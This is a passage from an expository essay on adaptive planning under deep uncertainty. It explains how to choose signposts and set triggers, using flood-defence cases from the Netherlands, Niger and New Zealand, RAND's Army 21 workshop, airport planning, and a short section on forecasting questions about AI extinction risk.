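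The connection between Troll and Soviet politics was hardly a secret either. According to a history of Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, officials in the Reagan administration wanted Norway to develop its gas faster, especially from Troll, to weaken the Soviet Union. A writer for strategy+business, a management magazine, does count the "Greening of Russia" among the Shell scenarios that came true. The case is good evidence that planners can turn a vague worry into a list of names. The evidence that Shell made any money from the list is much weaker.

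### Watching causes and watching results

Planners can watch the conditions around a plan or the plan's own results. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) calls these *environment signposts* and *performance signposts*. It presents an approach developed for the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water. For a flood defence, sea level is an environment signpost, and yearly flood damage is a performance signpost.

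Environment signposts usually give the earlier warning because they are closer to the source of the change. Flood damage depends on sea level, but also on storms, the state of the dikes, and how many people have built houses behind them. Variation in these other factors can hide the effect of a slow rise in sea level for decades. Similarly, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest tracking how often the Dutch storm-surge barriers close, and also how often the alarm for closing them goes off. Alarms are more frequent than closures, so a change in their number should show up sooner.

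Performance signposts, such as flood damage, tend to be more convincing than signposts such as global sea level. The plan exists to prevent flood damage, and some authority is already responsible for it. A minister can also more easily dispute what a few extra millimetres of global sea level mean for a particular dike than deny that a street has flooded.

Haasnoot and colleagues judge signposts by five criteria. A signpost should be *measurable*, so that someone can observe it and its critical value. It should be *timely*, revealing a change while there is still time to prepare and carry out the next action. It should be *reliable*, with little chance of a false or missed alarm. It should be *convincing*, which depends on sound science and a trusted source. Finally, it should have *institutional connectivity*, meaning that it fits the way the responsible bodies make decisions, so that a warning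 is more likely to reach someone who can act on it.

Few signposts do well on all five. The most convincing ones often concern extreme events, which are too rare to reveal a trend in time. Planners can then watch a *proxy*, which is easier to observe and tends to move with the thing they care about. For example, they can track average river flow in place of extreme floods, or a shortage of rain in place of crop damage.

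Planners can test how soon a signpost would reveal a change before they rely on it. The Dutch team generated many artificial weather records, some for the present climate and some for a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100. For each year, they calculated whether a standard statistical test would have detected a change by then. In half of the warming records, the test detected a significant change in the yearly rainfall deficit by some point between about 2025 and 2035. For average summer river flow, it took until about 2035 to 2045. If the climate followed that scenario, a water manager who watched only the river would detect the change roughly ten years later than one who watched the rainfall deficit.

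### A signpost as a statistic

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, make the idea of a good signpost more exact by defining a signpost as a statistic, a rule for turning raw data into a number. The average of the last 15 yearly flood peaks is a signpost under this definition, but the river itself is not.

This separates three things that are easy to confuse. The planner cares about some uncertain condition, such as whether floods are becoming more dangerous. The signpost is meant to track a particular quantity related to it, such as the true average flood peak in the current climate. What the planner actually has is an estimate of that quantity from a limited number of years. Raso and colleagues summarise the relationship as:

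informativeness = relevance × observability

*Relevance* is how well the true quantity tracks the uncertain condition. *Observability* is how well the estimate reveals the true quantity. The multiplication sign is shorthand for a calculation with probabilities:

P(*λ* | *d*) = ∫ P(*λ* | *δ*) · P(*δ* | *d*) d*δ*

Here *d* is the estimate, *δ* is the true quantity and *λ* is the uncertain condition. The planner works out how likely each value of the true quantity is, given the data, and then what each value would imply about the condition. If the link between *d* and *δ* or the link between *δ* and *λ* is very weak, the signpost is nearly useless.

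More relevant signposts are often harder to observe. If a city is worried about the flood that comes once in a hundred years, no signpost is more relevant than the size of that flood. But estimating it would take an extremely long record, and the climate might change several times before the estimate settled. The size of the flood that comes once in ten years is less relevant but much easier to observe.

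Observability has two parts. *Accuracy* means that the estimate is not systematically too high or too low, and *precision* means that it doesn't jump around by chance. Raso and colleagues point out that these conflict when planners choose how many years to average over. A simple case shows how. Suppose flood peaks are rising by *b* each year, and that individual years also vary randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of *s*. Averaging the last *n* years reduces the random error to *s*/√*n*. However, the average describes the middle of the window, so it lags behind the present by *b*(*n* − 1)/2. The expected squared error is therefore:

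*b*²(*n* − 1)²/4 + *s*²/*n*

The sum of the average's squared lag and squared random error is smallest when *n*²(*n* − 1) = 2*s*²/*b*², where *n* is the window in years, *b* is the yearly rise in peak flow, and *s* is the standard deviation of the peaks around that trend. If peaks rise by 10 cubic metres per second each year and *s* is 200, the best window is about ten years. The average then lags by 45 and has a typical random error of 63. A 30-year window cuts the random error to 37 but raises the lag to 145. A three-year window lags by only 10 but has a random error of 115.

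But the best window depends on *b*, the speed of the change, which the planners are trying to find out. If the peaks were rising twice as fast, the best window would be about six years. The planners' best option is probably to decide what speed of change would be dangerous and choose the window for that speed.

### How many signposts?

Raso and colleagues also judge the set of signposts as a whole. It should be *complete*, so that every uncertainty that could ruin the plan affects at least one signpost, and *parsimonious*, with no more signposts than necessary.

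A complete set of signposts can use one signpost to cover several uncertainties. For example, a river may flood more often because rain is getting heavier or because towns upstream have paved over fields. If the city would raise its levees in either case, it can monitor the river's flow without finding out the cause. It needs to tell the causes apart only if they call for different actions.

Extra signposts can give a false sense of confirmation. Suppose a planner thinks an assumption has a 10 per cent chance of failing, then sees a warning that is four times as likely if the assumption is failing as if it isn't. The chance of failure rises to about 31 per cent. A second, independent warning of the same strength would raise it to 64 per cent. But if the second signpost merely repeats the first, for example because both rely on the same gauge, the chance is still 31 per cent, and a planner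 who counts both warnings will wrongly put it at 64. The seven UN interventions raise the same problem, because all of them might follow from one decision in Washington.

Some signposts are informative only in combination. In the extreme case, an assumption fails if exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each has a 50% chance of holding. The planner then has to know about both conditions to tell whether the assumption has failed, and knowing about only one doesn't help at all. Raso and colleagues give a milder example, in which flood defences could withstand heavier rain or harder ground alone but not both together. Someone has to read such signposts together, which may not happen if the weather service monitors one and the planning office the other.

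There is also a case for monitoring a signpost that the plan doesn't strictly need, because it may show something that none of the planners' hypotheses can explain and prompt them to rethink the plan. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly worry that planners who derive every signpost from the plan may overlook developments they didn't consider when they made it.

### A test on the Niger River

Raso and colleagues tested their criteria on Niamey, the capital of Niger, on the Niger River. They imagined that the city had adopted an adaptive flood policy in 1985 and used real river data up to 2013 to see what its signposts would have shown. In their example, the levees could hold a flow of 2,000 cubic metres per second, and the city would accept a flood no more than once in 25 years on average. If the risk rose above that, the city would raise the levees to hold 2,700. The policy's critical assumption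 was that the river's behaviour would not change.

They compared two signposts. One was the average of the yearly flood peaks over the last 15 years, and the other was the highest peak in the last 25 years. To see what each could detect, they used a standard model of extreme events, the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a year's peak stays below *q* is:

exp(−exp(−(*q* − *μ*)/*σ*))

Roughly, *μ* is the size of a typical peak and *σ* is how much peaks vary from year to year. The risk reaches the acceptable limit when the chance of staying below 2,000 is 24 in 25, which gives *μ* + 3.2*σ* = 2,000. The average peak in the same model is *μ* + 0.58*σ*, so *σ* has more than five times as much weight in the risk as in the average.

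This can make the average badly misleading. Take a river with *μ* = 1,500 and *σ* = 150 (invented figures). Its risk is just acceptable, and its average peak is about 1,587. If *μ* falls to 1,400 while *σ* rises to 200, the average drops to about 1,515 even though the river now floods the city too often. The 25-year maximum responds to both numbers, so it is complete on its own, but it is very noisy. Under this model, the highest of 25 peaks varies as much as a single year's peak, while a 15-year average varies only about a quarter as much.

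In 1985, the average was fairly strong evidence that the levees were adequate, but the maximum was too uncertain to give the same assurance. The average began to rise in 1997, while there was no sign of change in the maximum until 2010. By 2012, both had passed the levels at which the city should act, even allowing for uncertainty about those levels. Raso and colleagues conclude that the average works as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation.

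That seems right, but the early warning was less useful than it sounds. The average rose for 15 years before it passed the highest of its possible critical values, and it did so in the same year that the maximum gave its confirmation. A city that waited for that value would have gained no time by watching the average instead of the maximum. A running maximum can also rise only when the river sets a new record for the period, so the city would get its confirmation from a flood of about the size that the levees were supposed to handle. Raso and colleagues say that the signposts gave no clear-cut signal, and the case covers only one history of one river.

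### How far would the news move a forecast?

The Niger test needed a mathematical model of the river. For many assumptions, nobody has a model, and planners must rely on people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute can measure a signpost's value from such judgements by asking forecasters how likely an event is and how much they would change their forecast of some later outcome if the event happened.

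The calculation compares how uncertain a forecaster is now with how uncertain he or she expects to be after learning the answer. Call the later outcome *U* and the possible warning *c*. Uncertainty about an outcome with probability *p* is its entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest, at 1, when the chances are even. The value of information is the expected fall in entropy:

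VOI = H(P(*U*)) − [P(*c*) · H(P(*U* | *c*)) + P(not *c*) · H(P(*U* | not *c*))]

Dividing this by H(P(*U*)) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove.

Suppose, in an invented case, that a planner gives an assumption a 10 per cent chance of failing. A possible warning has a 20 per cent chance of appearing, and if it does, the planner will raise the chance of failure to 30 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance must fall to 5 per cent, because the weighted average of the two outcomes has to be 10 per cent. The planner's entropy is 0.469 now, and would be 0.881 after the warning or 0.286 without it. The expected entropy is therefore 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405. Watching for the warning reduces expected entropy by 0.064, or about 14 per cent of the original uncertainty.

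A much more dramatic warning, one that would raise the chance of failure to 90 per cent but has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing, removes less than 6 per cent of the uncertainty. People seem drawn to such warnings. The institute's interviewers noticed that experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over more likely but duller ones.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of prediction, and asked each to name events, at successive dates, that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate. The results form a *conditional tree*, in which each branch shows how the forecast would change if an event did or did not occur. The interviews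 also help to find implicit assumptions, because people who say what would change their minds reveal what they have been relying on. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes similar work that aims to bring out experts' implicit models.

The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated a selection of them alongside ten popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

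The popular questions were fairly easy to beat, because nobody had written them to help forecast extinction. The scores were also low in absolute terms. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 with an ineffectual response, removed 6.3 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The second best, about whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030, removed 3.6 per cent. The best of the popular questions removed only 0.3 per cent.

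*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of a related project by the institute, reports a similar finding. Sceptical and worried forecasters typically differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The answer to one of the project's best questions for 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. When an outcome is so far off, even a well-chosen signpost may resolve very little of the disagreement in its first few years.

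McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the individual scores. With eight raters, one person's strong opinion can decide a question's rank, as it did for the question about AI systems shutting people out. The forecasters were also predicting how they would react to news, and they may react differently when it comes. The institute proposes to check this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. In the meantime, *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting site Metaculus, lets anyone forecast extinction together with each of the four most informative indicators.

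The measure also doesn't account for when the news arrives or whether anyone could still use it. The highest-scoring question, for example, is about large-scale deaths from AI. These would certainly change a forecaster's mind, but an overseer would want to have acted before they happened.

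## Setting triggers early enough to act

To go off early enough for anyone to act, a trigger must meet this condition:

time to detect + time to decide + lead time < time to the tipping point

The time to detect runs from the start of monitoring until the signpost reaches its trigger. The time to decide covers the meetings, inquiries and votes that follow. If a declaration lists triggers without these times, the overseer can't tell whether any trigger is early enough.

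It is easy to forget to allow time for deciding. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to warn about abrupt changes in the climate, counts this time separately from the time needed to carry out an action. A warning that leaves ten years to build a dike is of little use if no government will pay for one in that time. The review also cites a proposal to monitor political will, funding and the readiness of institutions alongside the physical system.

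### Which actions can wait

Dewar and colleagues think that taking every shaping and hedging action at once would usually be impractical, though not necessarily wrong. They ask planners to estimate, for each action, how soon the assumption it addresses could plausibly fail, how foreseeable that failure is, and how long the action would take to work. Planners then sort the actions with a "warning-time logic tree".

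An action can wait if planners expect a warning early enough for the action to work. In the dinner example, a forecast of rain comes hours ahead and asking for an indoor table takes minutes, so there is no need to ask on Monday. If the warning will come too late, planners should consider acting now. An army that relies on superior weapons may well see the first countermeasures appear, but Dewar and colleagues think that is generally too late to start developing a response.

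If planners expect no warning, they ask whether the action would still help once the assumption has clearly failed. Carrying picnic chairs indoors takes a minute, so it can wait until the rain starts. If the action would be too late by then, planners should consider taking it now. Clearing a room for the chairs takes longer, so the hosts should do it before the guests arrive. Planners can often split a response this way, doing the slow part early and leaving the quick part until it is needed.

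The tree leaves out how soon the assumption could fail, even though the planners have just estimated it. Suppose an assumption would fail without warning but can't plausibly fail for 20 years, and the hedging action takes five years. The tree puts this action among those to consider now, but the planners could safely wait more than a decade before starting it.

Dewar and colleagues use "now" to mean the current planning cycle. The Army's planners could influence spending no sooner than two years ahead, so the lead time of any action that needs new money includes those two years.

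### Counting back from the tipping point

For the actions that can wait, planners need to know how long they can wait. They find the latest decision date by counting back:

latest decision date = date of the tipping point − lead time

Haasnoot and colleagues mark these dates on maps of adaptation pathways, which are alternative sequences of actions for the same plan. Each action has its own deadline, and the slowest action has the earliest. A city that could build a barrier or raise its dikes against rising seas may therefore lose the option of the barrier years before it has to raise the dikes. The lead time also depends on existing structures, which builders may have to remove or may be able to extend.

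An action started after the date can still be useful, but the plan fails to meet its objectives from the tipping point until the action takes effect. People may sometimes prefer to accept that.

Nobody knows the date of the tipping point in advance, so planners have to count back from its estimated date under several scenarios. The fastest plausible scenario gives the earliest decision date and leaves the least time to collect evidence that it is the one happening.

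### A worked example

In an invented example, a city's flood defences will fail once the sea has risen by 300 mm, and a new barrier would take 15 years to build. The city's plan assumes that the sea rises by 5 mm a year, which would reach the limit in year 60. In the bad case, the sea rises by 12 mm a year and reaches the limit in year 25, so the city would have to decide whether to build the barrier by year 10.

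The city measures the average sea level each year and fits a straight line to the readings. Each reading differs from the true trend by random noise with a standard deviation of 30 mm. If the noise in one year is independent of the noise in the next, the standard error of the fitted slope after *n* years is:

30 × √(12/(*n*³ − *n*))

After ten years this is 3.3 mm a year, which is large compared with the 7 mm gap between the two cases. Suppose the city sets its trigger halfway between them, at 8.5 mm a year. The fitted slope will exceed the trigger about 14 per cent of the time if the true rate is 5 mm (a *false alarm*), and will fall short of it equally often if the true rate is 12 mm (a *missed alarm*).

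If the alarm fails to go off in year 10, it will usually go off later, because the city can keep measuring. By year 13 the chance that the slope is still below the trigger falls to about 6 per cent. But a barrier started then would open in year 28, three years after the defences had failed.

The city can lower both error rates by shortening the lead time. Suppose designing the barrier, buying the land and getting the permits takes five of the 15 years. If the city does this work in advance, only ten years of construction remain, and the decision to build can wait until year 15. By then the standard error is 1.8 mm a year, and both error rates fall to about 2.5 per cent. But if the city needs a two-year public inquiry before it can start, it must rely on eight years of data, and both rates rise to about 22 per cent.

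These figures are too optimistic if the noise is correlated from year to year, as it often is in sea level. El Niño and slower oscillations in the Pacific can keep the water off a coast unusually high or low for years, which looks like a trend. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between one year's noise and the next.

| Situation | Years of data | Standard error, independent noise | Each error, independent noise | Each error, correlated noise |
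|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year inquiry, 15-year lead time | 8 | 4.6 mm a year | 22% | 28% |
| Immediate decision, 15-year lead time | 10 | 3.3 mm a year | 14% | 22% |
| Immediate decision, 10-year lead time | 15 | 1.8 mm a year | 2.5% | 10% |

Correlated noise thus removes much of the benefit of waiting. With five more years of data, the city is still wrong one time in ten.

The example also assumes that the sea rises at a steady rate. If the rate instead starts at 5 mm a year and increases by 0.56 mm each year, the sea still reaches 300 mm in year 25. But the average slope over the first ten years is only about 8.1 mm a year, so the city would miss the alarm about 55 per cent of the time. Du Plessis and colleagues list a sudden change in the speed of the driving force as one reason extrapolating a trend can fail. A trigger tested only against steady trends may work badly against an accelerating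 one with the same deadline.

### What each mistake costs

Putting the trigger halfway makes the two errors equally common, which is sensible only if they are equally harmful and the two cases equally likely. Otherwise, the trigger with the lowest expected cost is:

trigger = *m* + (*s*²/*d*) × ln *R*

Here *m* is the halfway point, *s* is the standard error and *d* is the gap between the two cases. *R* is the chance of the slow case times the loss from a false alarm, divided by the chance of the fast case times the loss from a missed alarm.

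Suppose the two cases are equally likely, but a missed alarm would do five times as much harm as a false one. After ten years of independent noise, the best trigger is about 6.0 mm a year. Missed alarms fall to about 3 per cent and false alarms rise to about 38 per cent, but the expected harm is about a third lower than with a trigger of 8.5 mm a year. If the fast case has only a one in six chance, the best trigger goes back to 8.5 mm, because the lower probability exactly cancels the greater harm of a missed alarm.

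Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on that probability and may also disagree about the costs. The people who would pay for the barrier often aren't the ones who would drown in a flood. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) therefore treats choosing a signpost as mostly technical and choosing its trigger as partly political.

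A common statistical rule is to choose the trigger that comes closest to catching every real change with no false alarms. In the sea-level example, that rule would give 8.5 whatever a flood costs. Du Plessis and colleagues prefer to judge a warning by what people would do in response. If an action costs nothing and helps when the tipping point comes, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If it is expensive, false alarms waste money and may lead people to stop believing the warnings.

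A plan can have more than one trigger, with more sensitive triggers for cheaper actions. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by the chance that one at least as strong would appear if nothing had changed. They call a signal strong if that chance is below 5 per cent, moderate from 5 to 15 per cent, and weak up to about 25 per cent. A weak signal can be enough to start research or preparation, while a large investment normally requires a strong one. But for projects that take 20 or 30 years, they say it may be right to act on a weak signal, especially if projections agree with it.

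The invented city could therefore use a trigger of 6.0 in year 10 to start designing the barrier and a trigger of 8.5 in year 15 to start building it. A false alarm in year 10 would mainly waste design work and fees.

### Testing triggers before relying on them

Real signposts rarely fit such a simple formula, but planners can use a model to estimate the errors. Raso and colleagues did this for the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam between the Wadden Sea and Lake IJssel in the Netherlands. The dam must withstand any storm milder than the one expected once in 10,000 years. Their plan assumed that the dam had been renovated and that the authorities would decide around 2050 whether to change it. If the yearly chance of failure had risen to 1 in 5,000, they would raise the dam. If it had fallen to 1 in 12,000, they would remove part of the outer core and use the space for nature and recreation.

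For each possible trigger, Raso and colleagues calculated how often it would go off under present conditions and how often it would fail to go off at the tipping point. They did this for two causes of increased danger, faster sea level rise and stronger storm surges.

The rate of sea-level rise over ten years was an excellent signpost for the faster rise, but it could hardly distinguish stronger surges from no change. It succeeded partly because the model assumes that yearly sea level varies by only 6 mm around its trend, a fifth of the noise in the invented example. The yearly maximum water level, averaged over 20 years, worked for both causes, and a range of triggers kept its false and missed alarms reasonably low.

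Raising the dam unnecessarily would waste 380 million euros, and failing to raise it when needed would add flood risk worth 320 million. The researchers multiplied each cost by the probability of the corresponding error and added the results. The total was lowest for triggers between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on whether sea level or storms had changed. This method in effect treats "no change" and "tipping point reached" as equally likely, so planners who think change is unlikely should set the trigger higher.

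The same signpost could not reliably show whether the dam had become safer than necessary, because no trigger kept both errors low. This is unsurprising, since going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000 reduces the chance of failure by only a sixth, while going to 1 in 5,000 doubles it. Adding data from four neighbouring gauges reduced the risk of error, but it remained noticeable. The calculation also ignored any correlation between the gauges, even though one storm can raise the water at all five.

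When no trigger keeps both errors low, Raso and colleagues recommend finding a better signpost or changing the plan so that it relies less on monitoring. To rely less on monitoring, the city would build the barrier now or build something that will work however the sea behaves.

Researchers in New Zealand designed triggers by counting floods instead of fitting trends. They wanted to avoid five floods in ten years reaching a level that now has a 1 per cent chance of being reached in any year. Their trigger was five floods in ten years at the level that now has a 5 per cent yearly chance. They used the level with an 18 per cent chance as an earlier signal to start planning and consulting residents. They then combined tide-gauge records from six places with projections of sea-level rise under three emissions scenarios.

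The median estimates put the start of the ten-year period at 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the outcome to avoid. The trigger decade starts 11 years before the harmful one, but officials can't count five floods until the fifth has happened. If the fifth comes near the end of the trigger decade, they will have only a year or two left to act before the harmful decade begins.

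The researchers were 80 per cent confident that the signal would come before the harmful floods, but only 50 per cent confident that the trigger would. They also found it hard to choose a trigger that would come early enough without the risk of it coming decades too soon. They concluded that communities need social and economic triggers as well, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

The New Zealand triggers did not transfer well to other coasts. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, tides account for most of the variation in sea level, so the highest waters are all of similar height and a small rise turns a rare level into a common one. The signal, trigger and harm came so close together there that they left little time to act. Storm surges matter much more at Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where the same levels took much longer to reach and their possible dates overlapped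 more.

Planners also need to test a trigger using the schedule on which they will check it. The 14 per cent false-alarm rate in the invented example is for a single check in year 10. If the city checked every year from year 5 and acted on the first slope above 8.5, the rate would be at least 36 per cent, because the year 5 check alone has a 36 per cent chance of a false alarm.

One solution is to limit false alarms over a whole period. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) does this in a simulation where the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north collapse in year 1758. It sets the alarm levels using the first 400 years and allows a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per century. One of its indicators must also stay above a set level for three consecutive years before the alarm counts. This reduces false alarms but can delay detection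 by up to three years.

A test of a warning sign must include cases where nothing went wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a test using only systems that tipped shows how often the warning came before the change, but not how often it appears when no change follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning appears before 90 per cent of collapses and also in 20 per cent of systems that stay stable. If only 5 per cent of systems collapse, a system with the warning has only a 19 per cent chance of collapsing.

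### When no warning comes

Some failures are too rare for planners to learn much by counting them. A city that floods once in 100 years on average has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a flood. If the risk becomes five times as high, the chance is still 60 per cent. Ten years without a flood is therefore weak evidence that the defences are adequate. Tracking a proxy, such as the number of smaller floods, can help.

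Sudden failures are harder to deal with. Some systems do change in a recognisable way before they tip, because they start to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Each reading then looks more like the one before it. In the simplest model, the correlation between successive readings is:

*φ* = exp(−*αΔ*)

Here *α* is the speed of recovery and *Δ* is the time between readings. The correlation between successive yearly readings is 0.5 if disturbances halve every year and 0.87 if they take five years to halve. It approaches 1 as the speed of recovery falls to zero.

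This works only if conditions change slowly and random shocks are small. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, a large shock can push a system into a different state even if the system was not losing stability. Rapid change can do the same. Either can happen without the usual warning, so a steady *φ* doesn't show that the system is safe.

People may nevertheless treat it as if it did. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* models a manager who receives a warning when an indicator passes a trigger value, and finds that such a system can help balance the risk of tipping. In a model of this kind, though, a warning system makes managers more careful at first and bolder later if no warning comes. That boldness is reasonable if the system would have detected the danger, but dangerous if the failure gives no warning.

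These failures fall on the "no warning" side of the logic tree, so planners can wait only if they have a response quick enough to work after the failure. Haasnoot and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about flood defences that take decades to build. Being late would be disastrous, so waiting for a signal may be too risky, and the authorities may have to decide without one.

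## Protecting an assumption and preparing for its failure

An authority that can't wait for a warning can still take shaping and hedging actions. In Dewar's dinner example, repairing the faulty car is a shaping action, and arranging another way to reach the restaurant is a hedging action. Dewar calls insurance a classic hedge because it pays for damage but doesn't prevent it.

Dewar finds that shaping actions are usually easier to think of than hedging actions. To find a shaping action, planners only need to know what could break the assumption and whether they can influence it. If they could stop rain from spoiling a picnic, for example, they would not need to imagine the wet picnic in detail. To find a hedging action, they have to work out what they would need after the assumption failed, which means planning again.

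### Planning for a world in which it has failed

Dewar and colleagues recommend that planners start by treating the failure as certain, even though it is only plausible. The planners then write a *world*, a description of a future in which the assumption has failed for one of the reasons found in step 2. It needs only enough detail to make the failure vivid to the people who must respond. For example, if the Army's long-range weapons stop working, the engineers need to know which enemy system is defeating them, while the doctrine writers mostly need to know what the Army can no longer do in battle.

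Next, the planners design a *response*, an overall idea for coping with that world and the main actions this would require. It can range from a small adjustment to a complete restructuring, as long as it fits that world and the organisation could carry it out. Finally, they identify the hedging actions, which are only those that must start today to keep the response possible.

Suppose a hospital assumes that its one supplier of a drug will keep delivering. If the supplier's factory shut for six months, the hospital would move most patients to a substitute. Getting the substitute approved and training the nurses takes three months, so the hospital should start on those now. The rest of the response, such as ordering the substitute, which takes a day, can remain a written plan for now.

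This is laborious and could easily become impossible. If planners have *M* pairs of an assumption and a way it could fail, there are 2ᴹ − 1 combinations of failures to plan for: 15 for four pairs and 1,023 for ten. Dewar and colleagues therefore plan for each failure alone unless a combination clearly needs special treatment. They accept that this can miss failures that make each other worse, like the wet evening and the full dining room.

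Planners may have too many worlds to consider even if only one assumption fails in each. Dewar and colleagues report that business planners find more than six worlds unwieldy and that fewer than three suggests a lack of creativity. If planners have more than six, they should start with the pairs whose responses take the fewest resources to design relative to the risk, and leave the others for later planning cycles.

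### The Army 21 workshop

The Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran a three-day workshop to do this for the four assumptions that RAND had carried forward from step 2. RAND supplied a rough outline of one world for each assumption, two mainly technological and two mainly political. The participants filled in the details, designed responses, and looked for signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

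In one of the political worlds, the United States no longer acts as the world's policeman. Budget pressure, weaker industry, demands from multinational companies and the rise of the United Nations have slowly reduced its dominance. The UN still calls on the US Navy and Air Force but uses regional armies for land operations. The US Army has only a minor role abroad and gets a smaller share of the budget at home.

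The participants responded by redesigning the Army in three parts. A small combat force of three to five divisions could still fight abroad. A large body of reservists would provide assistance and training at home, and some regular troops would train and maintain the National Guard and the Reserves. Officers would rotate among all three. The participants expected this Army to spend much more time on domestic work, such as fighting drugs, controlling civil disorder, policing the border and educating people.

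The technological failures were easier both to prevent and to watch for. To keep its long-range weapons effective, the Army mainly had to spend enough on research into countering anything that might defeat precision guidance and stealth. Dewar and colleagues concede that this may look obvious, but they think it useful to show how heavily the doctrine depended on that research. The Army controlled few of the causes of American decline and had no clear signpost for it, so it had to rely mostly on hedging against it.

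### Actions that wait for a trigger

RAND's planners immediately carry out the part of a response that can't wait and may leave the rest until a warning comes. In adaptive policymaking, which Walker, Rahman and Cave introduced in 2001, planners write those later actions into the plan and set a trigger for each one in advance.

Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, extended the approach for airports, where a master plan typically looks 20 years ahead and relies on a single forecast of demand. Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, adopted such a plan in 1995, but unexpectedly fast growth had made it obsolete by 1999. Planners of Montréal's Mirabel airport forecast 40 million passengers by 2025, but it attracted so few that it closed to passengers in 2004. Because demand can turn out higher or lower than forecast, Kwakkel and colleagues prepare for opportunities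 as well as dangers. They distinguish eight kinds of action, shown here with mostly invented examples.

| Action | Starts | Purpose | Example at an airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Now | Reduce a harm that the plan will almost certainly cause | Insulate houses under the new flight path |
| Hedging | Now | Limit a harm that may or may not come | Build the terminal in modules in case demand is low |
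| Seizing | Now | Use an opportunity that already exists | Sign an airline that is asking for space |
| Shaping | Now | Make a helpful outside development likelier, or a harmful one less likely | Advertise to raise demand |
| Defensive | At a trigger | Protect the plan without changing it | Publish noise measurements when complaints rise |
| Corrective | At a trigger | Adjust the plan | Move night flights to another runway |
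| Capitalising | At a trigger | Use an opportunity that has appeared | Add a terminal module early |
| Reassessment | At a trigger | Reconsider the whole plan | Start again if the main airline leaves |

Reassessment is probably the most important addition. The other triggered actions keep the plan going, but planners reassess when the analysis and assumptions critical to the plan's success are clearly no longer valid, and they may then abandon it. People will presumably find it easier to agree on what should trigger a reassessment before they have spent years defending the plan.

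*Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) compares an adaptive plan for Schiphol with the master plan in computer experiments. The adaptive plan had a narrower range of outcomes, reducing the risk of bad ones without giving up much of the chance of good ones. In *Dynamic adaptive policies* (Yzer, Walker and colleagues, 2014), also on Schiphol, an adaptive plan did better on costs and benefits than a fixed one. These results are encouraging, but developers of the method took part in both studies, and both concern the same airport. In a simulation, every triggered action can also happen on time, which may not be the case at a real airport.

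### Switching between sequences

Adaptive policymaking still starts from one basic plan, and it gives planners little help in choosing that plan or the order of the actions. To help with both choices, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined adaptive policymaking with maps of alternative sequences of actions in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*.

Planners begin with a target and a set of possible actions. For each action, they estimate the tipping point, when it can no longer meet the target, under several scenarios. They then link the actions into sequences, so that a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point. They draw all the sequences on one diagram that looks like a metro map. Every route meets the target, but the routes differ in cost and side effects.

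Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on Lake IJssel, which stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They estimated that current policy would supply enough water for about 30 years, and that improving it would add roughly ten. Using water more efficiently in the surrounding regions would work until 2050–2070. Raising the lake slightly with the existing structures would work until 2050–2060. Raising it much further would require new structures but would work until after 2100. A government could therefore start by using water more efficiently, then raise the lake a little, and later choose between raising it more and switching farmers to crops that tolerate salt or drought.

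The map also helps planners notice when one decision removes another option. If the government protected the area from floods by installing large pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra water by raising the lake. The government could instead keep that option open by restricting what people build outside the dikes, even though it wouldn't need the higher level before 2080.

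Haasnoot and colleagues offer the case only as an illustration, and its dates are rough. They mention newer model results which suggest that current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. An error of that size may leave the order of the actions unchanged, but it could move a decision by two decades.

In a 2018 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues classify RAND's method and adaptive policymaking as ways to protect a basic plan, and pathways as a way to switch between sequences of actions. The approaches differ in degree, since planners who use pathways still choose a few preferred routes and prepare actions to stay on them.

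RAND's method seems to suit an organisation already committed to a plan, especially if the main threats are political events that nobody can model. Adaptive policymaking suits a large project whose managers can carry out the later actions themselves, such as an airport expansion. Pathways suit slow changes, such as a rising sea, when planners have several alternative actions and a measurable target. Haasnoot and colleagues say that a pathways map works best with one main objective, and that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to say when an action has stopped working. A map would probably not help the Army plan for losing its role as world policeman.

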